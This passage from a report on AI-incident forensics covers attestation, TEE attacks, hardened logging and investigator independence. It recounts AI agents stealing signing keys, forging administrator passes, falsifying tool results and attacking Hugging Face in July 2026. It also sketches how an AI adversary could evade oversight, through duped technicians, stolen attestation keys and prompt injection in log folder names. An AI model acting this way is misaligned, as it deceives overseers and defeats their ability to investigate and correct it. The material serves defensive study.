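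A counter helps expose deletions from the end of a log, which a hash chain alone does not reveal. If the chip adds one to its counter for each entry, a log with 990 entries can't be complete when the counter is at 1,000.

### Measured boot

Most business computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys, counters and registers. Each register holds one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice there and can only extend the register, by sending the TPM a measurement m (the hash of a piece of software). The TPM then replaces the old value r with a new one:

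r′ = H(r ‖ m)

Suppose that a register starts at r₀, which is all zeros, and somebody switches on the file server:

1. The firmware, which is the code built into the machine, hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) to get m₁. The TPM computes r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m₁), and the bootloader starts.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, to get m₂. The TPM computes r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂), and the kernel starts.
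3. The kernel hashes the logging program to get m₃. The TPM computes r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃), and the logging program starts.

Real machines spread the measurements over several registers. Each program's hash enters a register before the program runs, so a malicious kernel has already been recorded by the time it starts. To restore the honest value of r₂, the kernel would have to find a measurement that hashes to that value, which is infeasible. Restarting the server resets the register to zero, but the server then measures everything again.

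The calculation is the same as in a log's hash chain, but the register is inside the chip, where an adversary can't overwrite it.

A TPM does not take measurements itself, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, the IETF's general description of attestation, so the accuracy of its record depends on the firmware that takes the first measurement. If an adversary can replace that firmware, the replacement can send the TPM the hash of a trusted bootloader and start a different one.

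### Remote attestation

An outsider can learn the contents of the registers through a signed statement from the TPM, called a quote. The exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier, which is whoever checks the server, sends a nonce (a random number that it has never used before).
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the registers and a count of the server's restarts.
3. The server returns this quote with a list of its measurements.
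4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the list, and compares each measurement with a list of expected values.

The nonce prevents an adversary from reusing a quote that the TPM signed before the break-in. The list of measurements needs no separate protection, because a false list would produce the wrong register values.

The signature is convincing only if the key belongs to a real TPM, so the manufacturer issues a certificate for it. Birkholz and colleagues call the manufacturer an endorser and whoever supplies the expected values a reference value provider. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, such as the engineer's expert. In their passport model, the server gets a result from a verifier and shows it to the expert. In their background-check model, the expert receives the quote and passes it to a verifier. The background-check model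 suits the engineer better because her expert can choose a verifier that her employer doesn't run.

Measured boot does not detect a break-in on a machine that is already running. If a server boots on Monday and an AI system exploits a kernel flaw on Tuesday without restarting it, the registers still hold Monday's values and the quote passes. Restarting the server every night would force the AI system either to break in again after each restart or to change something that the next boot measures.

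A quote also describes only the moment it is signed. If the engineer's expert sends a nonce in April, the resulting quote gives no information about 3 March, so the company must have collected quotes all along. It could use the outside party's latest signed receipt as the nonce and then anchor the quote. Anyone could later confirm that the TPM signed the quote after the receipt was issued and before the quote was anchored.

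The expert would also need the expected values for March, because every software update changes the hashes. A level 3 adversary could add its own logging program to the list of approved programs. Anchoring the list would stop it from doing so after the event. A common format for these lists was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

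The verifier may also be checking the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include attestation. A client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

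An AI system on the file server could try something similar by forwarding the expert's nonce to a clean machine and returning that machine's quote. To prevent this, the company could record each server's TPM key in advance, outside the server's control, so that a quote from another machine would fail verification.

### Trusted execution environments

A TPM quote covers a whole operating system, and a flaw in almost any part of the kernel could let an adversary reach the logging program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much software the logger depends on. The processor sets aside encrypted memory that the operating system cannot read. Intel's SGX does this for part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do it for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The processor measures what it loads into the protected memory and signs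 a report, much as a TPM signs a quote.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that its design treats the hypervisor as an adversary. The hypervisor runs the virtual machines on a server and normally has complete power over them. SEV-SNP is meant to stop it from reading a virtual machine's memory or changing it undetected. But the hypervisor can still pause, copy and resume the virtual machine, and it controls the devices the virtual machine appears to be connected to.

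Suppose the engineer's company runs its logging program in one of these virtual machines. An adversary that controls the hypervisor can't edit the entries in memory, but it can pause the logger and copy the weights in the meantime. It can also send a false event through a device it controls, which the logger will record and sign. The processor's report proves that a particular program wrote the entry on genuine hardware, but not that the information the program received was true.

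The logger is more useful if the action has to pass through it. If the company runs the gateway for its agents' tool calls inside a TEE, and the file server accepts only calls from that gateway, an agent can't bypass the gateway to reach the files.

Attestation would also have detected the modified harness that Dai and colleagues used to write false records into a valid hash chain, because the modification would have changed the harness's measurement. It would not have helped with SWE-agent, whose released version dropped rejected tool calls from its record, because the expected measurement would have been the hash of that faulty version.

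TEEs now extend to the accelerators that run AI models. Nvidia's H100 shipped with a confidential mode in 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The accelerator signs a report about its firmware and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. An AI company could use this to show which software was serving a model on a given night. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of ways to identify agents, mentions SVIP, a method for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output. If a model issued the command to copy the weights, such an attestation might reveal which one.

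### Moving entries out of reach

Human intruders often tamper with logs. *HardLog* cites a finding that forensic analysts saw evidence of tampering in 72% of their attack investigations. A system could protect each log entry by sending it to a separate device before letting the event go ahead, but this would be too slow for a busy machine, which can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second. When the researchers saved small blocks of data one at a time over a USB connection, they could save only about 12,000 a second.

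The system delays only the most dangerous events. When a program starts or changes its permissions, the computer pauses it until all the entries so far are stored on a small external board. Entries for less critical events, such as file reads, reach the board within 15 milliseconds. The computer can add new entries to the board but can't change old ones.

Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, found that even a naive attack could tamper with a log in about 5 milliseconds, so a 15-millisecond delay in protecting entries may be too long. Their system, OmniLog, protects every entry before the event it records takes place. A small program with more privilege than the operating system holds the entries in a separate area of memory, and another trusted component later saves them to a protected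 drive.

Mishra and Sekar object in *Sealing the Window* that both designs need special hardware, although Gandhi and colleagues say OmniLog can use features already in common processors. Mishra and Sekar's own system, WinSeal, runs on ordinary Linux machines and sends entries to a locked-down server.

| System | How long an entry is exposed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| HardLog | None for critical events, up to 15 milliseconds for others | 6.3% |
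| OmniLog | None | 3.2% on Arm processors, 3.6% on x86 |
| WinSeal | Usually 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, always under 10 | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable because those for HardLog and OmniLog are averages over ordinary applications such as web servers and databases, while WinSeal's benchmarks produced unusually many of the events it logs.

Protecting log entries quickly helps little if the system never creates them. Gandhi and colleagues compared 164 published kernel exploits with seven sets of logging rules, including five based on security standards. On average, even the best set covered only 15.4% of the events in an exploit. Five of the seven logged nothing for more than 40% of the exploits. OmniLog therefore records every request a program makes to the operating system.

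Overload can also cause logs to lose entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing systems lost 31% to 98% of entries under heavy load, while the paper's own software, Nitro, lost almost none.

These systems help the engineer mainly by preserving the record of how an adversary took over the file server. That record could show another program gaining administrator access at 02:10, a few minutes before the copy. As with Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, entries made after the takeover are still unreliable.

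None of this is ready-made protection against a level 3 adversary. OmniLog assumes that the company's IT administrators are trustworthy. HardLog's board lets administrators delete old entries remotely, so an AI system with their credentials might be able to delete them too. HardLog is also still a prototype, and its code repository has been read-only since August 2025.

### Attacks on the hardware

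Several attacks since 2025 have broken the security guarantees of TEEs. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot.

Two of these attacks read secrets from encrypted memory. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. Anyone who can watch the memory traffic can match encrypted values to likely contents and eventually work out a key. WireTap did this to Intel's SGX with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

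TEE.fail extended the method to newer servers with DDR5 memory, also using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers obtained keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases from fully updated machines. They could then run AI workloads with no protection while appearing to pass Nvidia's attestation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker also has to control the server's operating system.

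The other interposers interfere with memory instead of only reading it. Battering RAM used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its developers work. The module behaves normally until someone flips a switch. It then redirects the processor to the wrong parts of memory, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an earlier version, The Hacker News explains. The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP, but only with older DDR4 memory.

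De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues did something similar with DDR5 in *DDRop* (September 2026). Their interposer discards data that the processor is trying to save, and the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. The encryption doesn't reveal this because old data still decrypt correctly. With TDX, the researchers could put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the cost is under $200, that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, and that no simple software patch can fix the problem.

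The manufacturers' main answer is that they never promised to stop physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop. This position is consistent, but it leaves physical attacks as a risk for customers who use a TEE to avoid trusting a cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers.

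Mior, another attack from 2026, needs no physical access. The researchers' own account, XCA's *Mior* (2026), describes how software can send some of the processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The part of the processor that sets up SEV-SNP's protections completes its checks even though the protections are not in place. The attacker can then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports that the attacker must control the server's hypervisor and its BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), and that the researchers demonstrated the attack only in a laboratory.

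### An adversary without hands

An AI system can't install an interposer, but it might get a technician to do it unknowingly. An adversary that controls a company's administration could raise a repair ticket for a faulty memory module and have a prepared replacement delivered. To the technician, this would look like an ordinary repair. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installing their interposer takes minutes.

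Installing the interposer would leave evidence that an edited log does not: an order, a delivery, a visit to the server room, and a technician who could later remember the job. The interposer would also stay in the server until somebody removed it. An AI system would have to decide whether framing the engineer was worth that risk. There is little evidence on whether one would try. In the July 2026 incident, one of OpenAI's agents considered emailing a stranger for access to data and gave up when another agent objected.

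A stolen attestation key makes the risk much smaller. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, say that a key they extracted "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". Somebody outside the engineer's company could buy a server, extract its key at home and sell it to the AI system, which could then forge reports with no further help. If the company's verifier accepts any key that Intel has certified, it will accept the forgeries.

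The company can prevent this by accepting only the keys of its own machines. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this restriction when physical possession of a device makes attacks possible, since a machine on the owner's premises may be safer than one owned by somebody else. The adversary would then need to get an interposer installed in the company's own server room.

Even this doesn't stop an attack like Mior. A level 2 adversary that already controls a server's hypervisor and BIOS could carry out such an attack without help on a vulnerable machine. A manufacturer can often block a software attack with an update, but until it does, a valid report from that server is weak evidence against the engineer.

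### Devices that do less

A device with fewer functions gives an attacker fewer ways to break in. A log server usually has remote login, user accounts, software updates and a program for searching the entries, while simpler devices leave most of these out. An attacker can exploit a flaw in any of these features or use a stolen password.

Write-once storage has no command for changing what it already holds. Some discs are write-once because recording physically alters them. Other products enforce the rule in software, and an adversary that controls that software may be able to disable it. Cloud storage that a provider describes as unchangeable also relies on software, so a level 4 adversary inside the provider might still change the records.

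*HardLog* identifies two practical problems with write-once drives. Somebody has to replace them when they are full, and an administrator who wants to read one remotely has to go through the computer it is attached to. If an adversary controls that computer, the computer can return a false log even though the true one is untouched on the drive. The engineer's expert should therefore remove the drive and read it on another machine.

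A one-way network link, also called a data diode, carries entries to a recorder but has no return path, so an AI system that controls every computer on the sending side can't log in to the recorder or request deletions. One common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other.

The same design prevents the recorder from requesting a lost message again. The sender can number its messages and send each one several times. If one message in a thousand goes missing at random, sending three copies reduces the loss to about one in a billion. The recorder can also detect missing messages from gaps in the numbering. But an adversary on the sending side can still send false entries, or enough junk to fill the recorder's storage.

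A passive network recorder works from a copy of the traffic. On an optical cable, a splitter diverts some of the light to the recorder, which has no way to transmit and no address on the network. The recorder doesn't depend on the file server's log, so it can capture a transfer that the log omits. But it captures only traffic that passes through the splitter, so it would miss a copy made onto a portable drive.

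Recording everything takes a lot of storage. A 10-gigabit link running at full capacity carries about 108 terabytes a day. The company could keep complete traffic for a few days, then keep only a summary of each connection, with the two addresses, the times and the amount of data.

If the software that receives traffic on these recorders also interprets it, a specially made message could exploit a flaw and damage the stored records, even with no return path. It is safer to have the recorder save the data without interpreting them and to analyse a copy elsewhere. Someone should collect the data in person, because remote access for administrators would give a level 3 adversary a way in.

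### What encryption hides

Most traffic is encrypted, so a recorder's logs usually can't show which file somebody copied, which account they used or what commands they gave. The logs can show which machines communicated, when, and roughly how much data they exchanged. If the traffic passes through a relay, the logs may show only the relay's address.

This can still be enough to test a log entry. According to the file server's log, the copy began at 02:16 and the session closed at 02:41. If the weights took up one terabyte, the link must have averaged more than 5 gigabits a second for those 25 minutes. If the recorder recorded only a few megabytes leaving, the entry is false, even if it has a valid signature and ten witnesses. If it recorded a terabyte leaving on a different night, the time in the entry may be wrong.

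A recorder inside the company could also show which machine connected to the file server at 02:14. A connection from a server the engineer never used would support her account. If the connection came from her laptop, the record wouldn't show whether she or an agent running on the laptop made it.

An adversary could make the one-terabyte transfer harder to notice by spreading it over 30 days, since about 33 gigabytes a day might look like ordinary backups. The summaries would still include the transfer, but someone would have to know which address to look for.

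### What the hardware still depends on

Attestation depends on the manufacturer's signing keys. Anyone who obtained those keys, or could compel the manufacturer to use them, could certify a key that was never inside a genuine chip. A level 4 adversary that controlled the manufacturer's systems could therefore forge reports for many companies at once.

Firmware updates are another possible route of attack, because they can change how the processor behaves. In February 2025 Google reported that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check the signatures on these updates, according to Unmitigated Risk, so an attacker could load malicious code underneath SEV-SNP's protections. Refusing updates would not solve the problem, because updates also fix flaws like this one.

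If a level 3 adversary controls the verifier's own machine, it can make the verifier report that every server passed. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party could first ask the verifier to attest to its own software, but someone has to check that attestation too. It would be simpler for the company to keep the original quotes and measurements. The engineer's expert could then repeat the checks on a separate computer, using expected values obtained directly from the software's makers.

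Even if all these parts work, they show only which software ran. *AI Identity* argues that a TEE will run any code it is given and an audit trail will record any action, but neither can verify that the intent behind an action was legitimate. In the engineer's case, perfect attestation could establish that the approved copying program ran at 02:16 with a valid token from her account, but not whether she or an agent started it.

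A security key would narrow this gap. This small device signs a request only after its owner touches it, and some models also check a fingerprint or PIN. If the company required a touch for every large transfer, an agent with her token could not start one alone. But most security keys have no screen, so an agent on her laptop could ask her to confirm a routine login and use her touch to approve the transfer instead. The log would then contain a valid approval from her. To rule this out, the device would need its own display showing what she was about to sign, and she would have to read it.

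## Keeping investigators and their tools separate from the suspected models

A forensic system consists of the machines, keys, staff and analysis tools used to collect and interpret the engineer's logs, attestation reports and network records. An AI system that can reach the forensic system may be able to change the findings without altering any records.

### What has to be separate

An auditor could check a forensic system for eight kinds of overlap with the systems it investigates.

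| Keep separate | Shared element that lets a suspect in | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | One login that works on both the company's servers and the evidence store | Use the company's most powerful account to try to read, change and delete a dummy file in the evidence store |
| Networks | A service that both sides can reach, such as a backup system | From a machine on the suspect's side, try to reach the forensic machines directly and through each shared service, then try to change the firewall rules |
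| Signing keys | A key, or a key-storage service, that both sides can use | Sign a dummy finding with each of the company's keys, old ones included, and see whether the forensic system accepts it |
| Monitoring settings | A settings file or alert list that an agent can edit | Turn off an alert from an agent's account and time how long an outsider takes to object |
| Suppliers | One cloud provider or login service behind both sides | Block each of the company's suppliers for a day and see whether the investigators can still read the evidence |
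| Staff | A person who runs the AI system and also investigates it | Compare the two staff lists and find out who can overrule or dismiss the investigators |
| Analysis models | The suspected model, or another from the same developer | Identify the exact model behind every analysis tool and, where the files are available, compare them with a hash recorded before the incident |
| Investigators' communications | The company's email, chat or phones | Suspend the investigators' company accounts and have them arrange a meeting |

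Separate accounts, networks and keys can keep evidence away from a level 3 adversary, which controls the company's administration. A level 4 adversary might still reach the evidence through a supplier or an analysis model, and a level 5 adversary might reach it through a phone call.

The events of July 2026 show why some of these tests are worth running. OpenAI reports that on 13 July, agents stole the key that its package store used to sign administrators' passes. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key, along with code for forging passes, in a part of the store that anyone could read. They used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but until they replaced the key, an agent that held it could have forged another pass.

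Agents can also change the network. On 19 July, they set up load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI is now adding firewalls that its workloads cannot modify. A forensic network needs at least that much protection, and it could receive evidence over a one-way link.

At Hugging Face, agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. They also got into the company's messaging platform, so any responders who discussed the attack there might have revealed their findings to the attacker.

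Monitoring settings need protection too, because an agent that can edit an alert's recipients can silence it.

Separate staff can help when a company's own people have grown used to a problem. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. An outsider might also have misjudged this alert, but would have had less reason to keep the experiment running.

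### METR and Redwood's investigation

The three investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, not for OpenAI, the company they were investigating. But they worked on OpenAI's premises with data it supplied, and did most of the analysis with its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model credits.

OpenAI controlled what the investigators saw. They could not collect data from its systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack, but they could ask for more data and interview staff. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, and then about 200 more.

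On the second visit, METR tested whether the transcripts it had were enough. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It found the transcript for only three of the 15. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

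This test worked because OpenAI had recorded the message board and the transcripts separately. It could reveal missing transcripts but not deleted messages, because the sample came only from messages still on the board.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the machines that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the board much, because it saw them try to delete messages and fail, and they had little reason to persist. But METR had no transcripts from after 13 July. OpenAI says agents had forged an administrator's pass to the package store by about that date, so they may have been able to edit messages for a week before the board was copied. It would be a useful second check to look on the board for each message in the transcripts, at least for messages written before the transcripts end.

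The times of events also depended partly on the agents' own records. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from times that appeared in the agents' tool results. When it hid known times and estimated them, the typical error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. But these times came from transcripts in which some agents had falsified tool results. OpenAI separately supplied correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. That is a small check, and an error of a few minutes could matter to the engineer, whose case depends on what happened between 02:14 and 02:16.

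### Why they used a suspected model

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. If the average was only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300. METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The credits cost about $300 a transcript, which is cheap compared with paying people to read them.

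The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read those reports and some of the original passages.

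Even this left too much to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and on the third visit the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the searches. One of those searches was about agents that evaded security checks, though the investigators had read results from an earlier, smaller version of it.

The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for tampering found 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that founded the message board, so METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

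Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a hostile code change to Hugging Face under an innocent label, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another agent running on Sol suggested that the first account had, if anything, overstated the problem. It reasoned that the other agents on the message board had approved the change, and that the attacker might have thought the code's owner had too.

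METR noticed no outright lies in either account but is not confident that it would have. It says its investigation was "not robust" to deception by the agents doing the analysis. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them.

This separation matters more when the finding is that something did not happen. If Sol reports a falsified tool call, a person can check the transcript, but a person could confirm its report that no agent edited past entries only by reading everything. METR's account of what the agents did is therefore better supported than its account of what they did not do. The same problem could harm the engineer if the company's AI tool reports no sign that another program used her session.

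### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face used a model with no known connection to the attack, though it hadn't planned to. It first sent its logs to commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

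Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, so no stolen credentials left the company during the analysis. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and it advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

At that point, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. If it had chosen a commercial OpenAI model to analyse the attack, it might have chosen one of the models that carried it out.

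METR's investigators ran into similar refusals when they started using Sol, until OpenAI switched off the safeguards for them. If OpenAI had declined, the investigators could not have done much of their work with that model, which shows another disadvantage of relying on a suspected model's developer.

Hugging Face's evidence came partly from a machine that the agents had controlled. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had used a hijacked machine outside both companies as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, and GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

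The agents had full control of that machine and could have falsified its logs, so it was essential to compare them with Hugging Face's own logs. The agents might have been able to alter some of those too, because they had also gained control of some of the company's servers.

OpenAI's records provided a better check. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where its agents had been storing files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigation showed that an attacker had taken them. It had also independently found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun its reconstruction before the two companies' teams made contact. The later timeline is less independent because, according to Forlini, OpenAI contributed to it.

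Using an unrelated model removed one conflict of interest, but it did not make the model's analysis accurate or protect the machines the model ran on. An intruder that has moved through several of a company's clusters, as these agents had, may be able to reach the analysis model too. The company should therefore run that model on its forensic network and record a hash of the model's files in advance.

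### Log entries that mislead a model

A language model receives its instructions and the log it is reading as one stream of text. It can usually tell them apart, but not reliably, so anyone whose text ends up in the log could influence the analysis. An AI system can do this without breaking into the log, because it can choose its file names, the descriptions of its code changes and the wording of its error messages.

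In the engineer case, the AI system could name a temporary folder "export-requested-by-" followed by her username. The file server would correctly log the folder's name, and a model that summarised the log might report that she had requested an export. More boldly, the AI system could put an instruction in the name for any automated reader to treat backup-7 as routine maintenance, which security researchers call prompt injection. It could also generate so many entries that a summary leaves out the important ones.

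In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a model asked only what had happened repeated the invented sentence every time, which gives some idea of how easily a false statement gets through. That result measures belief in a false statement, so it can't be used as the rate at which models follow hidden instructions.

Some misleading text is accidental. SANS, a security training organisation, published an account by someone who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. It describes logs full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. That was probably the safest way to remove an intruder, but rebuilding a machine can destroy evidence that might clear somebody, so investigators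 should copy its disks first.

A company could reduce the risk by removing free text before a model reads the log, leaving only times, machines, account codes and amounts of data. But this can also remove evidence. In July, the agents communicated through folder names, so removing those names would have deleted the entire conversation. It may be better to have one model read the log without free text and another read the full version, and to investigate any disagreement. Neither model should be able to change the evidence, contact other systems or start new programs. A hidden instruction could then corrupt a model's summary but not the original record.

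### What the remedies cost

Using models from different developers helps counter the bias of any one model to the extent that they make different mistakes. The best model in Dai and colleagues' tests missed 51% of altered records. Suppose the company uses two models that each miss that many. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 26% of altered records will get past both. If they miss exactly the same records, the figure stays at 51%.

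Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and sometimes on one another's output. The two reviews in METR's investigation erred in the same direction, but they ran on the same model, so they are weak evidence of how two developers' models would compare. The company can measure how much the models' mistakes overlap by giving both the same 100 altered records. If each model misses 51 and 45 of those records are the same, the second catches only six that the first missed.

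A second model would also double much of the cost, which could add several hundred thousand dollars to an investigation as large as METR's. People would have to resolve disagreements between the two models, and there could be more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of clean records and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will wrongly flag nearly 10%. A developer may refuse to let a rival's model read its transcripts, in which case investigators could run a downloadable model on an isolated machine.

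Random checks by people are good at measuring how often a model gets things wrong. If 1% of its summaries are false, a person who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false summary. At an hour each, those checks would take about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. Each check may take longer, since METR found that passages from the transcripts were hard to understand without a lot of context.

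Random checks are much worse at finding one important falsehood. If only one transcript out of 1,300 shows who framed the engineer, someone who reads 100 at random has about an 8% chance of finding it. People should also choose the sample themselves. METR let Sol choose one of its random samples, which would have allowed a deceptive model to leave out incriminating entries.

An investigator can estimate how much a model's search misses by adding invented falsifications to a copy of the records and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 45 out of 60, it misses about a quarter. If the search found 96 real cases at that rate, the estimated total would be about 128. If the model finds all 60 invented cases, the investigator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of cases like those.

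The last condition is hard to meet, because an adversary's falsifications may be subtler than the investigators', and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Writing realistic cases also takes skilled people several days, and METR had only six days on site. The investigators must keep the invented records out of the real evidence. Before they start, they could give an outsider a hash of the list of invented cases, so that they can later prove which ones they made up.

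Outside investigators can push a company to look harder. METR's tracing test exposed a large gap in the transcripts, which OpenAI then filled. But an outsider's independence depends on the terms of its work, and METR's terms favoured OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could remove any information that was not already public. Its own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope.

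METR included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word in the public one. As a safeguard, METR opened the public report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate OpenAI's key findings, in work that assisted OpenAI's lawyers.

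A company could agree on better terms before anything goes wrong. The investigators should be able to copy raw records, choose their own samples and use their own analysis tools. They should also have the right to publish their conclusions, with a short list of permitted reasons for removing details and someone outside the company to settle disputes. The company would give up some control over its secrets and reputation, and the investigation would need a lot of staff time. For example, METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and almost four weeks passed between its first visit and publication.

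The engineer's case should take much less work to investigate. The decisive records may cover only one night and a handful of machines, so people could read those in full and use models only to search the rest. Her expert should receive the same raw records as the company's investigators, and should not have to use the company's AI tool to read them.

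## Establishing facts when most digital systems are suspect

Even with the raw records, the engineer's expert would still need a program to recompute the hashes. If a level 4 adversary controls the supplier of that program, the program could report that an altered log is intact. The expert could read the program's source code first, but the computer runs machine code, which may not match the source.

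### Trusting trust

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that the computer runs. The compiler is also a binary, and somebody made it with an earlier compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how he had used this to hide a back door in Unix, the operating system he helped to create:

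1. He added code to the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it would insert a back door. The login program would then accept a password that Thompson knew as well as the user's own.
2. He added more code so that, whenever the compiler translated its own source, it would insert both additions into the new binary.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
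4. He removed both additions from the source.

After that, anyone who compiled the clean source got a compiler with the back door in it, and reading the source of either program would not reveal it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. He added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, or in a processor's built-in code, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

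A compiler could similarly make the expert's log checker accept one particular altered log. The expert could inspect the checker's binary, but only with another program. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson's demonstration also corrupted the tool that displays a binary's instructions to hide the back door.

The attack needs only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post whose writer got the original code from Thompson and ran it. Thompson had once let another group at Bell Labs copy the corrupted compiler, and accounts of what followed differ. Wheeler says that nobody detected the attack. According to the blog post, the group noticed that the compiler grew every time it compiled itself, and they eventually ended up with a clean one. The growth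 was due to a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided. Thompson, quoted in the post, recalls that the group broke the back door without finding out what it was.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's partial way out uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source code s, and the second compiler T. The check has four steps:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. This confirms that the checker has the right source and settings, but it doesn't clear A, because a corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself exactly.
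2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B₁. Its bytes will normally differ from A's, because T translates source code in its own way. But if s really is the source of A, B₁ should behave just as A does.
3. Compile s with B₁ to get B₂.
4. Compare B₂ with A.

If A does only what s specifies, A and B₁ behave the same way, so they should compile the same source into the same binary, and B₂ should match A bit for bit. If A contains a back door that is not in s, the comparison will fail, because steps 2 and 3 did not use A and B₂ will therefore not contain the back door.

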